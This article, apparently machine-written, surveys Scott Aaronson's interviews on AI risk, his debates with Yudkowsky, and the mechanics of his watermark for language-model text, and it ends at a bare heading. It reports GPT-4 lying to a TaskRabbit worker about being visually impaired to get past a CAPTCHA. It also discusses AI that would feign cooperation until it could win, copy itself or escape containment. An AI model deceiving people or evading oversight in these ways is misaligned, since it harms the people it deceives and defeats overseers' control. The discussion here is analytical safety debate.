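# Scott Aaronson's podcast interviews on AI safety and watermarking

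## The interviews and when they were recorded

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs the Quantum Information Center. He has spent about 25 years studying what quantum computers could and could not do. From 2022 to 2024 he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He gave several long interviews during and after his leave. The fullest, with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of AI, came out in April 2023.

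He also writes a blog, Shtetl-Optimized, which he started in 2005 and described to Filan as "sort of my living room". His views usually appear there first. Filan opened by asking about a recent post on what Aaronson calls "reform" AI alignment, and had also learned of the watermarking work from the blog. When an interview comes out, Aaronson tends to post it with a few paragraphs of comment and sometimes a transcript, then argues with readers below the post.

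Aaronson works in complexity theory, the study of the resources, such as time and memory, that a computational problem inherently requires. He likes to explain it with school arithmetic. If two numbers become twice as long, adding them takes twice the work. Multiplying them by the school method takes four times the work, because each digit of one number must be multiplied by each digit of the other. Both problems belong to the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like some fixed power of the input's length. Finding the prime factors of a number looks much harder. The best published methods for ordinary computers take time that grows exponentially with the cube root of the number's length, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on the unproven belief that no fast method exists. Complexity theorists want to prove theorems about such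 questions, and Aaronson brought that aim to AI safety, which had very few theorems.

At OpenAI, Aaronson worked on language models, programs that write text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model takes the tokens so far (up to 2,048 in the public models Aaronson described to Filan) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At a setting called temperature 1, the software picks at random according to the model's probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. Aaronson said that after "The ball rolls down the", GPT gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 percent.

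Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. In a 2023 roundtable whose transcript Aaronson posted as *Will AI Destroy Us?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the difficulty as programming a system to do X and having it do something that is like X but not exactly X. AI safety is a broader term that also covers people using a working system to do harm. Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI, a hidden watermark for AI-written text, was aimed at that kind of misuse.

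### Two episodes from 2020

Aaronson seems to have appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast only twice. Both interviews date from 2020, about two years before OpenAI approached him, so they contain nothing about his work there. Episode 72, *Scott Aaronson: Quantum Computing*, came out on 17 February 2020. Fridman had only about an hour and a half with him and chose to spend it on quantum computing. Episode 130, *Scott Aaronson: Computational Complexity and Consciousness*, followed later that year. It covers simulated universes, Roger Penrose's theory of the mind and the pandemic, and spends about twelve minutes on chatbots, according to the timestamps on Fridman's site.

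Those twelve minutes are a useful record of what Aaronson thought about AI before he had a professional reason to think about it. They start with the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as thinking if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. Some years before the interview, journalists had reported that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed. When they called Aaronson for comment, he said he worked on quantum computing and was the wrong person to ask, and they replied that the chatbot was online and he could try it. He asked it questions like whether Mount Everest is bigger than a shoebox, and got evasive answers. It seemed to him no significant advance on ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, mostly by repeating people's own words back to them.

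Earlier in the same conversation, Fridman had proposed that a convincing emulation of consciousness is as good as consciousness. Aaronson responded by asking whether Fridman would call a machine conscious if it passed the Turing test by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but Aaronson asked him to suppose that someone could build it. Aaronson did not give his own answer, but said that people had debated the question ad nauseam.

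GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a few months before the recording, impressed him far more. He said it did not pass the Turing test either, but was clearly a major advance on anything the world had seen. It could write a passable poem on a given topic in a given poet's style, often better than he could have written. He was pretty sure its essays would earn at least a B minus in most high school or even college classes. He had wondered for some time why nobody trained a chatbot on the whole web. Part of the reason was the cost, which he guessed was tens of millions of dollars and Fridman corrected to four or five million. He said GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic, balancing parentheses, and word problems about where things are in space, because it only predicts what comes next and does not switch to exact reasoning when it should. He thought human brains probably do a lot of prediction too, but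 can use other mechanisms when they need them.

Before they discussed these weaknesses, Fridman had asked whether a GPT-5, 6 or 7, built by the same process, might do something people couldn't distinguish from reasoning. Aaronson said that nobody knew where the limit was. GPT-3 was basically GPT-2 with a larger network and more training, and it was noticeably better. He guessed that returns would have to diminish at some point, because it surely couldn't be that simple, but added, "I wish that I had more to base that guess on."

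By the time he spoke to Filan, he had changed his mind. He said he had not foreseen the success of GPT or of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. He may have been optimistic about machine learning, he said, but "not at all sufficiently optimistic" about what would happen as people scaled it up. His only defence was that hardly anyone else had foreseen it either, and he repeated it at the roundtable a few months later.

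The admission is fair, but it makes him sound more wrong than he was in the 2020 transcript. He had already told Fridman that GPT-3 would have surprised him a few years earlier, and he offered diminishing returns as a hunch, without giving a date. Still, later progress went against the hunch. In 2023 he told Filan that the latest models could do high-school word problems but struggled with college mathematics. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Aaronson reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. The conjecture, which comes from his own field, is that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, although they can compute the similar-looking determinant. Theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. Today's systems differ from GPT-3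 in more than size, so the proofs do not settle what scaling alone can do, but they do show that the weakness at mathematics he pointed to in 2020 was not a lasting one.

### How OpenAI recruited him

Aaronson told the story of his hiring on AXRP. He was less of an outsider to AI than his work in quantum theory might suggest. He had studied AI for a year or two in graduate school, around 2000, but left because he could not make clean mathematical statements that answered the questions he cared about. He had taken a course from Stuart Russell, who later turned to AI safety, and had read Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, since 2006 or 2007. In about 2010, he taught Paul Christiano at MIT. Christiano's project for Aaronson's quantum complexity course grew into a joint paper on quantum money. Christiano went on to a doctorate in quantum computing,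 then left the field for alignment and helped found OpenAI's safety group.

Although Aaronson knew the people and the arguments in AI safety, he kept his distance for some fifteen years. He never thought very powerful AI was impossible, but he could not see a research programme. He told Filan that even if a problem is the most important in the world, a scientist needs some way of making progress on it.

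About a year before the AXRP interview, a reader of Aaronson's blog commented to ask how much money it would take for him to stop wasting his life on quantum computing and work on alignment, which the reader considered the one thing that really mattered. Aaronson, who was mostly having fun with the exchange, replied that he was flattered but that money was not the main thing. He wanted to know whether the field could yet offer a concrete problem that he could make progress on.

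Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety group, read Aaronson's blog, and Aaronson thought John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, did too. Leike emailed Aaronson to ask how serious he was, said OpenAI had problems for him to think about, and offered him a year at the company. Leike then put him in touch with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Aaronson found Sutskever extremely interesting but concluded that the plan could not work, because OpenAI was in San Francisco and his two young children, students and postdocs were all in Austin, as was his wife, who is also a professor there.

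OpenAI told Aaronson to work remotely. He could visit every month or two and keep running his quantum computing group, and the company would pay his salary so he would not have to teach. He accepted but still wondered why they wanted him. Part of their answer was that they hoped famous theorems about checking the claims of an untrusted but powerful prover might carry over to AI.

Aaronson's planned one-year leave at OpenAI became two years. When he spoke to Filan, he did not know whether he would stay in the field, and said it moved so fast that quantum computing would almost be a relief. In January 2024 he told The Texas Orator (2024), a student publication, that he had been on leave "for a couple of years now". *Scott Aaronson — Quantumania* (2024), an episode of the podcast Infinite Loops, lists him as a former visiting researcher on OpenAI's alignment team from 2022 to 2024. The team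 ended soon after he left, and Aaronson (2026) calls it the "now-defunct Superalignment team" in *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*. He has continued to work on alignment. A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds a group in Austin that looks for ways to apply theoretical computer science to alignment, as he explained in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in December 2025.

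The dates matter when Aaronson talks about OpenAI. At the time of the AXRP interview, he worked for the company, and it was still deciding whether to release his watermark. By the time of the 2025 talk, he no longer worked there and knew the outcome.

### The interviews from 2023 onwards

According to a note in the AXRP transcript, Aaronson and Filan spoke before Microsoft released its chatbot, Bing chat. That can only be true of part of the conversation, because Aaronson mentions Sydney, Bing chat's notorious persona, and Filan mentions tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They were probably still recording a few weeks before the episode came out.

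Two more conversations followed quickly. The Gradient's *Scott Aaronson: Against AI Doomerism* covers his early scepticism about alignment and how AI's progress changed his mind. On Coleman Hughes's podcast, he joined a roundtable with Marcus and Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone. Aaronson had GPT-4 turn YouTube's automatic subtitles of the roundtable into a readable transcript, which he then corrected by hand, so the text is a tidied version of what the three men said.

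In May 2024, Alexis Papazoglou of the Institute of Art and Ideas interviewed Aaronson about AI for half an hour at HowTheLightGetsIn, an ideas festival in Hay-on-Wye. Aaronson was unprepared, but in *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!* he ranked the interview among the recorded AI conversations he was happiest with, and thought it might convey the most of his worldview per minute.

Unlike the others, the interview with Dan Faggella has almost nothing technical in it. Faggella wanted to know what kind of AI would be a "worthy successor" to humanity, and thought a future AI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to people as human values are to a sea snail. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson recounts replying that something like the Golden Rule might be universal, so that every thriving civilisation would agree on it just as they would agree that 5 is prime. If he was wrong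 about that, he found it hard to have any preferences about the future at all.

Later in 2024, Aaronson appeared on Liv Boeree's Win-Win, in an episode called *The Race to AGI and Quantum Supremacy*, and recorded an interview on alignment for Hidden Layers, the podcast of the company KUNGFU.AI. He forgot to share the Hidden Layers interview on his blog for about a year, until he listed it with newer interviews in *Podcasts!* (Aaronson, 2025).

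The newer interviews are mostly about quantum computing, as was his Clearer Thinking interview during his leave. In one, a nine-year-old interviewer asked about time travel. In December 2025, Aaronson posted an hour-long interview with The Quantum Bull on quantum hardware. QuEra's *Scott Aaronson, Professor of Computer Science, UT Austin* (2026) is a similar survey with Yuval Boger. His blog is a better source for his thinking on alignment after 2024.

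| Date | Interview | Main subject, and length where known |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Lex Fridman, no. 72 | Quantum computing; about an hour and a half |
| Later in 2020 | Lex Fridman, no. 130 | Complexity and consciousness; about two hours |
| April 2023 | AXRP, with Daniel Filan | Alignment, watermarking, the move to OpenAI |
| May 2023 | The Gradient | The case against AI doom |
| July 2023 (recorded about a month earlier) | Coleman Hughes, with Yudkowsky and Marcus | Whether AI will destroy humanity |
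| May 2024 | Clearer Thinking, with Spencer Greenberg | Quantum computing |
| May 2024 (recording) | Institute of Art and Ideas, with Alexis Papazoglou | The future of AI, consciousness, safety; half an hour |
| 2024 | Dan Faggella | Moral philosophy and successors to humanity; 85 minutes |
| October 2024 | Infinite Loops | Billed as "Quantumania"; 72 minutes |
| Late 2024 | Win-Win, with Liv Boeree | The race to AGI, quantum supremacy |
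| Late 2024 | Hidden Layers, with Ron Green | Alignment |
| 2025 | 632nm | P versus NP |
| November 2025 (posted) | The Quantum Kid | Time travel and computation; 24 minutes |
| December 2025 | The Quantum Bull | Quantum hardware; about an hour |
| March 2026 | Yuval Boger | Quantum computing; 50 minutes |

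## Why Aaronson rejected near-certain doom and avoided timelines

Aaronson took the risk from AI seriously in these interviews, but he would not call doom nearly certain or say when it might come. Much of the case he made to Filan on AXRP is about how science makes progress, and little of it is about AI.

Aaronson began by granting that machines could outthink people. The human brain has limits for mundane reasons, such as the energy it needs and the width of the birth canal, and he saw no reason it should be the most intelligent thing physics allows. The arrival of much smarter entities would be as big a deal for humans as the arrival of humans was for other animals.

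His next premise was that a field needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something external to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory decades before it had interesting experiments. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had almost no theory but enormous amounts of data. Alignment had neither, and people tried to reason from first principles about what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do. Aaronson compared this to theology, though not as an insult.

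GPT gave researchers data on how people misused a real system, such as to cheat on homework or mass-produce propaganda, and on which countermeasures worked. Aaronson's own example of a problem small enough to work on was watermarking. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk in Montenegro, Aaronson (2023) advised starting where you can make progress, whatever the worry.

Filan asked what stopping students from cheating had to do with the survival of civilisation. Aaronson replied that if a continuous line runs from GPT to an existentially dangerous AI, there should be a path from safety measures for one to safety measures for the other. If no such line exists, he said, there may be less to worry about. That last step doesn't follow, because a dangerous AI might arrive by a sudden jump. A few minutes later, Aaronson said that in that case he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that humanity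 was doomed. His argument therefore depends heavily on AI improving gradually.

### Orthodox and reform alignment

In November 2022, nearly halfway through his first year at OpenAI, Aaronson had set out the disagreement in *Reform AI Alignment*, a blog post with the same title as the later slides. He named the two schools after branches of Judaism, calling Yudkowsky's orthodox and his own reform, and listed eight differences between them.

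Aaronson said that orthodox researchers worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while it pursues some strange goal, and that they fear "foom", a leap from harmless to murderous within hours or days. He worried at least as much about bad people using powerful AI, which he expected to become an existential risk much earlier. He pictured a disaster more like climate change, where informed people see the trouble decades ahead but can't align everyone's incentives to prevent it.

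The two schools also differed over who should act. The orthodox expected a few elite engineers to settle humanity's fate, and talked of a "pivotal act", such as using an aligned AI to impose worldwide surveillance so that nobody could build a misaligned one. Aaronson feared that such an act might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and he considered winning over the public close to a moral duty. He told Filan that the orthodox emphasis on secrecy was one reason he had kept away, because secrecy lets wrong assumptions fester. He would want researchers to withhold results only when he could see clearly how publishing them would put someone in danger.

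He also doubted that a hostile AI could conquer the world through intelligence alone. It would still need a stable power supply, good ways of acting on physical things and probably some human allies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher closer to the orthodox side, replied point by point in the comments. He thought the first four contrasts were slanted but basically right, and the other four unfair. He said that Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting as long as six months, and that an AI could get power and allies fairly easily by playing dumb, persuading people or hacking. Kokotajlo guessed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI only about a year before AIs could deceive and plan on their own. He put the chance of people doing so in that year at about 5 percent, and the risk from misaligned AI a lot higher.

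Kokotajlo agreed that alignment gets very little feedback from reality, but he saw this as a reason for pessimism because people have a terrible record of solving problems without such feedback. Aaronson's case has a gap here, since a lack of feedback is a good reason for a scientist to pick a different problem but doesn't make the original problem any less dangerous.

One reader in a discussion titled *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* complained that the labels presented AI safety as a religion and would only encourage tribal warfare.

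### Whether deceit would come gradually

Aaronson expected a warning because he thought AI would learn to lie the same way it learned everything else. He told Filan about someone who had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. GPT wrote code with a condition called "not five", which checked whether the number was five. Aaronson put GPT's ability to deceive at about the level of a preschooler. He expected AIs that lied badly, or that fooled one person and not another, to appear well before any AI that could plot to take over the world.

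He drew a comparison with mathematics, where successive versions of GPT had moved from failing at basic problems to solving high-school ones. But he also told Filan that machine learning models sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and that nobody could prove such a jump would not be dangerous. In 2023 it was reasonable to bet that deceit would emerge gradually, and there was some evidence for it, but he did not claim much more than that.

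At the roundtable, Yudkowsky answered that an AI smart enough to be dangerous would also be smart enough to cooperate until it expected to win. He said you can't find out whom to trust with a billion dollars by giving people five dollars and seeing whether they steal it. Aaronson replied that anyone who stole a billion dollars had probably shown some dishonesty earlier in life. Hughes added that small frauds teach people to build defences against large ones. Both replies assume that the early frauds happen and that someone notices them, which Yudkowsky doubted.

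Yudkowsky also argued that humanity wouldn't get to retry. He thought it would probably solve alignment given 50 years and unlimited attempts, but that the first serious mistake would kill everyone. Aaronson conceded that if we live in a world with only one try, "then I think that we're screwed", and Marcus agreed, but neither accepted that we do live in that world. Aaronson suggested that if GPT-10 turned out to be the first hostile superintelligence, people would already have GPT-9 to help fight it. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would side with the humans. Aaronson said he didn't know, and that maybe it wouldn't, but that his one disagreement was with Yudkowsky's certainty.

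Aaronson was disputing only that the probability of doom is close to one. Everything he said at the roundtable is compatible with a risk that most people would find horrifying.

They also disagreed about how much a warning would help. Aaronson described how Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley trained a language model to lie and then found a representation of the truth in an inner layer of the network. He hoped that such a lie detector might catch a deceptive AI. Yudkowsky predicted that the detector would go off for an AI not quite clever enough to route its thoughts around it, and asked, "Now what?" He expected companies to carry on for fear of China. Aaronson thought the world would have a much better chance of stopping if someone could point to a clear experiment.

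Yudkowsky already wanted to stop AI development. He proposed a treaty that would put all chips capable of training AI into monitored data centres, with signatories ready to destroy a rogue data centre by conventional means. Aaronson could imagine a threat imminent enough to justify intervention but was not ready to go that far, since airstrikes on data centres could themselves start a catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted that safety research could make enough progress fast enough, though he did not deny that it could make some.

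Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, made a harsher version of that complaint in December 2024, in response to Aaronson's Win-Win interview. He argued that the AI companies had no idea how to make advanced AI safe but were recklessly pushing ahead. Aaronson had met a gentler form of the objection in early 2023. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he recounts how rationalist friends in the Bay Area asked him how he could defend OpenAI's existence. When he asked whether they would rather he didn't work on safety there, they told him to please continue, and wondered only why he didn't seem more sad and defeated. That is a fair defence of his taking the job, but it doesn't answer the charge against OpenAI.

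### Timelines and the 2 percent estimate

Filan first asked whether AI would pose an existential risk any time soon. Aaronson said he could not predict what researchers would discover a few years ahead in his own tiny field, quantum computing theory, so he could hardly forecast what AI would do to civilisation over a century. When people insist on a number, he likes to tell them that if he were good at such forecasts, he would be a multibillionaire investor and not a professor. At the roundtable he said that the AI of 2043 might want to replace humanity, keep people as pets or go on helping them like a more powerful ChatGPT, and that all of these possibilities were worth considering.

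Aaronson was willing to predict one year ahead. He told Filan that he expected language models to become more and more integrated with the web and with everything else people do on computers, and Bing chat added some of this almost at once. He also expected people to give the models errands, such as emailing someone, reading the reply and acting on it, though it is less clear that he meant within the year. The errands took longer. In mid-2023 he described AutoGPT, a program that let GPT act on its own online, as pretty ineffective so far, though he expected that to change. OpenAI did not release Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and place orders on websites, until January 2025.

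Aaronson predicted that with so many people using chatbots, someone would probably take their own life after talking to one, and he said companies should decide beforehand how to respond. A news story reported such a case before the episode came out, and Filan added a note about it to the transcript.

Aaronson gave no probability of doom on AXRP or at the roundtable, but he had published one the month before the AXRP episode. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2 percent. The estimate arose from a misunderstanding of an earlier post, in which he had said that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this figure, which he called his "Faust parameter", for his estimate of the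 actual risk, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him to justify it.

Aaronson gave a probability "way higher" than 2 percent for an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century, whether from nuclear war, climate change or something else. He expected AI to be involved somehow, because it would be involved in everything, and pictured the survivors huddled around a fire, arguing about how much of it was AI's fault. He gave a similar or perhaps higher chance that the AI race would play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He admitted that such estimates may rest on made-up numbers. The post doesn't contradict his refusal to give dates, since 2 percent is not a timeline, but the interviews alone don't show how low he put the risk.

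### Whether a smarter AI would be a better one

In the same post, Aaronson made an argument that hardly comes up on AXRP. The orthodox case relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far more intelligent than Einstein's could devote itself to making paperclips. Aaronson accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely without some effort to separate intelligence from goals. He proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead.

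Aaronson drew his evidence from human history. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He also argued that the more moral side in the Second World War attracted more of the best scientists, partly because it was more moral, though he named Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. His emotional answer, as he called it, was that being asked to fear an alien just because it was smarter reminded him of the bullies who had tormented him at school.

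But education works on people who already have some capacity for empathy. At the roundtable, Yudkowsky said that any sufficiently smart system can learn what humans approve of, because that is a question of fact, but that whether it cares is a separate question. Aaronson said that one of the great open problems in machine learning is how far good behaviour from training carries over to new situations. That seems a better answer than the one from the war.

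Aaronson's disagreement with Faggella over sea snails and the Golden Rule bears on the same point, because more intelligence offers little comfort if we can't understand the morality that comes with it. In the comments on the blog post about the interview, Faggella said he hoped Aaronson was right but suspected the rule was mostly a mammalian thing. Aaronson then told another reader that he had never claimed to be confident that morality is objective, and only wanted the possibility considered. He thought some of morality plausibly extended to any mammals that care for their young and can betray their allies, but he had trouble extending it to sea snails.

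### What would change his mind, and what happened

Filan asked what would make Aaronson more worried. He said the whole discussion would change the first time an AI deceived humans "for some purpose of its own", copied itself over the internet or covered its tracks. He planned to write a blog post listing such fire alarms, so that people could agree on their responses in advance.

He then described evidence that could move him into Yudkowsky's camp. It would come from a measure on which smarter AIs clearly scored higher, and which people could still score when the answers were better than any human's. If researchers had agreed that scores above some level were dangerous, and the trend then pointed into that range, he would have an argument for slamming on the brakes that anyone in business or government could understand. His best candidate for the measure was open mathematics problems, such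 as the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP and those Paul Erdős had offered money for, because people can recognise a solution even when they can't find one.

AI was nowhere near solving such problems in 2023, and two years later it was still mostly an assistant. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted that September, Aaronson said AI could help an expert get unstuck on a proof in their own field but almost certainly could not write the whole paper.

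In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson called it one of the central open problems of discrete geometry in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. By August, OpenAI had solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each (Willison, 2026). In November, Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann Hypothesis as a special case. The same month a startup, Physical Superintelligence, used Claude to prove a conjecture about quantum speedups that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) was disappointed that humans hadn't proved it first, which he thought they very likely would have done with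 some more years.

One part of his proposal has held up well, since people can still use software to check answers they could not have found. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how an OpenAI model spent three weeks writing 1.2 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. In September, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with an external force applied to the fluid. Aaronson thought no human had yet read and understood it, but a model had also checked it in Lean.

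The part about extrapolation has held up poorly. In the summer of 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The proof came a few months later. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve, and without that number nobody can plot a success rate. Above all, nobody had agreed beforehand how much mathematical ability would be dangerous. Aaronson never named a level, so his condition for joining Yudkowsky, as he stated it, has not been met and perhaps could not have been.

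His condition about deceit is harder to judge. At the roundtable he described tests that the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano ran, had done on GPT-4 before its release. GPT-4 worked out how to hire someone through TaskRabbit to help it pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired. Aaronson called this the testers' most notable success. GPT-4 could not copy itself, an ability he had also described to Filan as a warning sign.

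GPT-4 deceived a human while pursuing a task that the testers had given it, so on a strict reading the case does not show an AI with a purpose of its own. It fits Aaronson's prediction that people would catch AIs deceiving them long before one could take over, but we can't tell from it whether a smarter AI would hide its aims and wait, as Yudkowsky expected.

Aaronson had declined to say when the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, might start. He now thinks it has started, and he hasn't waited for the strict conditions to be met. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even sceptical computer scientists would have told you to wake them when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the great open problems of mathematics. Now, he wrote in September, "the wild prophecies have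 come true". He proposed a looser test than the one he had given Filan, asking whether the news of the past few weeks, sent back twenty years, would have looked to him like the beginning of the Singularity. He answered that it absolutely would.

Aaronson also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. But he still didn't accept near-certain doom. He saw enormous uncertainty about the outcome, which he thought depended on how well people directed AI's power. Yudkowsky's question about what anyone would do after the alarm went off has held up better than Aaronson's hope that clear evidence would make stopping possible. The evidence is, as Aaronson says, on the front pages, and the models are still improving every month.

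In February 2026 Aaronson (2026) hosted Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, for a talk in Austin. That autumn he began teaching a course on alignment theory. The first reading was Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect ruin, and a later one was *AI as Normal Technology*, which presents a far calmer view. Aaronson wrote that it was the first course he had taught in which several huge developments relevant to the subject happened during the semester.

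## How his watermark works and why OpenAI did not use it

In the summer of 2022, soon after he joined OpenAI, Aaronson was looking for something a complexity theorist could do for AI safety. Trolls had been very convincingly impersonating people on his blog, and he realised that GPT would make this much easier. On AXRP he listed other misuses he had in mind, such as imitating someone's writing to incriminate them, mass-producing propaganda and cheating on term papers. All of these depend on hiding that an AI wrote the text, so they would become harder if OpenAI could later prove that a text came from GPT.

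The obvious way to identify GPT's text is to keep a copy of everything it writes. Filan wondered whether OpenAI could store only scrambled fingerprints of the text, as websites do with passwords. But a fingerprint of three paragraphs no longer matches once a student deletes one of them, and a search for matching snippets could reveal what other people had been asking GPT. Aaronson had also pointed out in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, that a database can't separate text that only GPT would have produced from text that anyone might, such as a list of the first hundred primes. He still thought OpenAI should keep logs in case the police needed them.

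Another method is to train a second AI to recognise the first one's writing. Edward Tian, a Princeton undergraduate, had released one such tool, GPTZero. Aaronson told Filan that OpenAI had released one too, which he mistakenly called DetectGPT. DetectGPT came from researchers at Stanford. OpenAI's tool was the AI Text Classifier, which the company withdrew in July 2023 because it was not accurate enough. Aaronson said such tools did better than chance but had flagged parts of the Bible as machine-written. He expected any given detector to get worse as language models got better at predicting what a human would write.

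That forecast looks doubtful now. By August 2026 he was sending colleagues to Pangram, a detector that doesn't use watermarks, as he wrote in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. According to an explanation quoted by one of his readers, Pangram works because companies now train their models to prefer some ways of writing to others, whereas GPT-2 and GPT-3 imitated the whole range of human writing and so were the hardest models to detect. Another reader complained that Pangram had flagged much of a children's book that the reader's wife had written. With a watermark, at least, one can calculate how often the detector will flag human writing by mistake.

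### How the software picks a token

A simple watermark would slightly raise the model's probabilities for certain words. That could make the text worse, and readers might notice the favoured words. Aaronson's scheme leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words.

The watermark relies on a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. For each possible next token, the function turns that token and the four before it (an N-gram with N = 5) into a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. When p is small, the exponent is large, so an unlikely token is picked only if its r is close to 1.

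Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens:

| | Probability p | Pseudorandom number r | r^(1/p) | Detector's score if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Second token | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 2.30 |

The scheme selects the second token here, although the model gave it a lower probability. If the four preceding tokens were different, both values of r would be different too. Over many such choices, the scheme selects the first token 70 percent of the time, which matches the probability the model gave it.

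A few lines of calculus show that each token wins with the right probability. If we treat the r's as independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, then r^(1/p) is below x exactly when r is below x^p, which happens with probability x^p. The probability density of token i's value at x is the derivative, p_i·x^(p_i − 1). For token i to win with that value, every other token must have a value below x. The probability of that is x^(1 − p_i), because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. When we multiply the two expressions, the powers of x cancel, leaving p_i. Integrating from 0 to 1 then gives p_i as the probability that token i wins.

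To tell a single watermarked answer from an ordinary one, a user would have to break the pseudorandom function. The watermark doesn't lower the quality of the text, which Aaronson says people found hardest to accept.

But the proof covers only one choice at a time. The same four preceding tokens always produce the same r's, so a model that received the same prompt twice would write the same answer twice. Aaronson suggested to Filan mixing in some true randomness, which would weaken the signal. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir found a better solution in 2023. Their model writes normally until it has made enough random choices, then uses that stretch of text to seed the pseudorandom choices that follow. Aaronson credits them with achieving true cryptographic indistinguishability.

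### How the detector finds the signal

The detector recomputes r for every N-gram in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). It needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. A reader of the 2026 post didn't understand how detection could work without the prompt, and Aaronson replied that this was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme solved.

In ordinary text the r's are uniform, and each term of the sum has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so a hundred tokens should score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. In watermarked text the chosen tokens tend to have high r's. When the model is evenly split between two tokens, the software takes the one with the larger r, and the average term rises to 1.5. A hundred such choices give an expected score of 150. Fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary texts of that length would score that high.

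For k equally likely tokens, the average term is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. When k is large, this sum is close to ln k plus the Euler–Mascheroni constant, which is about 0.577. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson was pleased that this constant appeared in his proof, and he promised details soon. He never published the paper. He says that by the time he sat down to write it, the field had absorbed his scheme and moved on. In August 2026, a reader asked where the constant came from, and another reader posted an answer from ChatGPT.

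If the model is certain of the next token, then p = 1 and the average term stays at 1, so that choice adds no signal. A list of the first 200 primes can therefore carry hardly any watermark. Aaronson thinks most computer code leaves plenty of room for one, since a programmer can choose variable names or write c=b+a for c=a+b. A reader objected that automatic formatters and house style remove much of that freedom.

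Aaronson's theorem gives the amount of text the detector needs. It depends on δ, the average entropy per token, which measures how unpredictable the next token is, and on α, the acceptable error rate. Over T tokens, the watermark raises the score by an amount that grows at least in proportion to δT, while random scatter grows only as the square root of T. The signal has to exceed the scatter by a factor of about the square root of log(1/α), so the number of tokens needed grows as (1/δ²)·log(1/α).

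Halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text needed to detect the watermark, but cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype. Aaronson said in the lecture that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice.

In the lecture, Aaronson described the prototype and the general idea, but gave a rule only for the case where all tokens are equally likely. On AXRP, he gave the full rule and the detector's formula, and said how the bound grows. Other researchers had independently rediscovered some of the ideas by then, so he felt he might as well talk about them.

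Aaronson believes his was the first watermark proposed for large language models, but the idea of watermarking machine-written text is older. In the comments on the lecture, Ernie Davis pointed him to a 2011 paper about marking Google Translate's output so that Google would not train its translator on it.

### Edits, translation and secret keys

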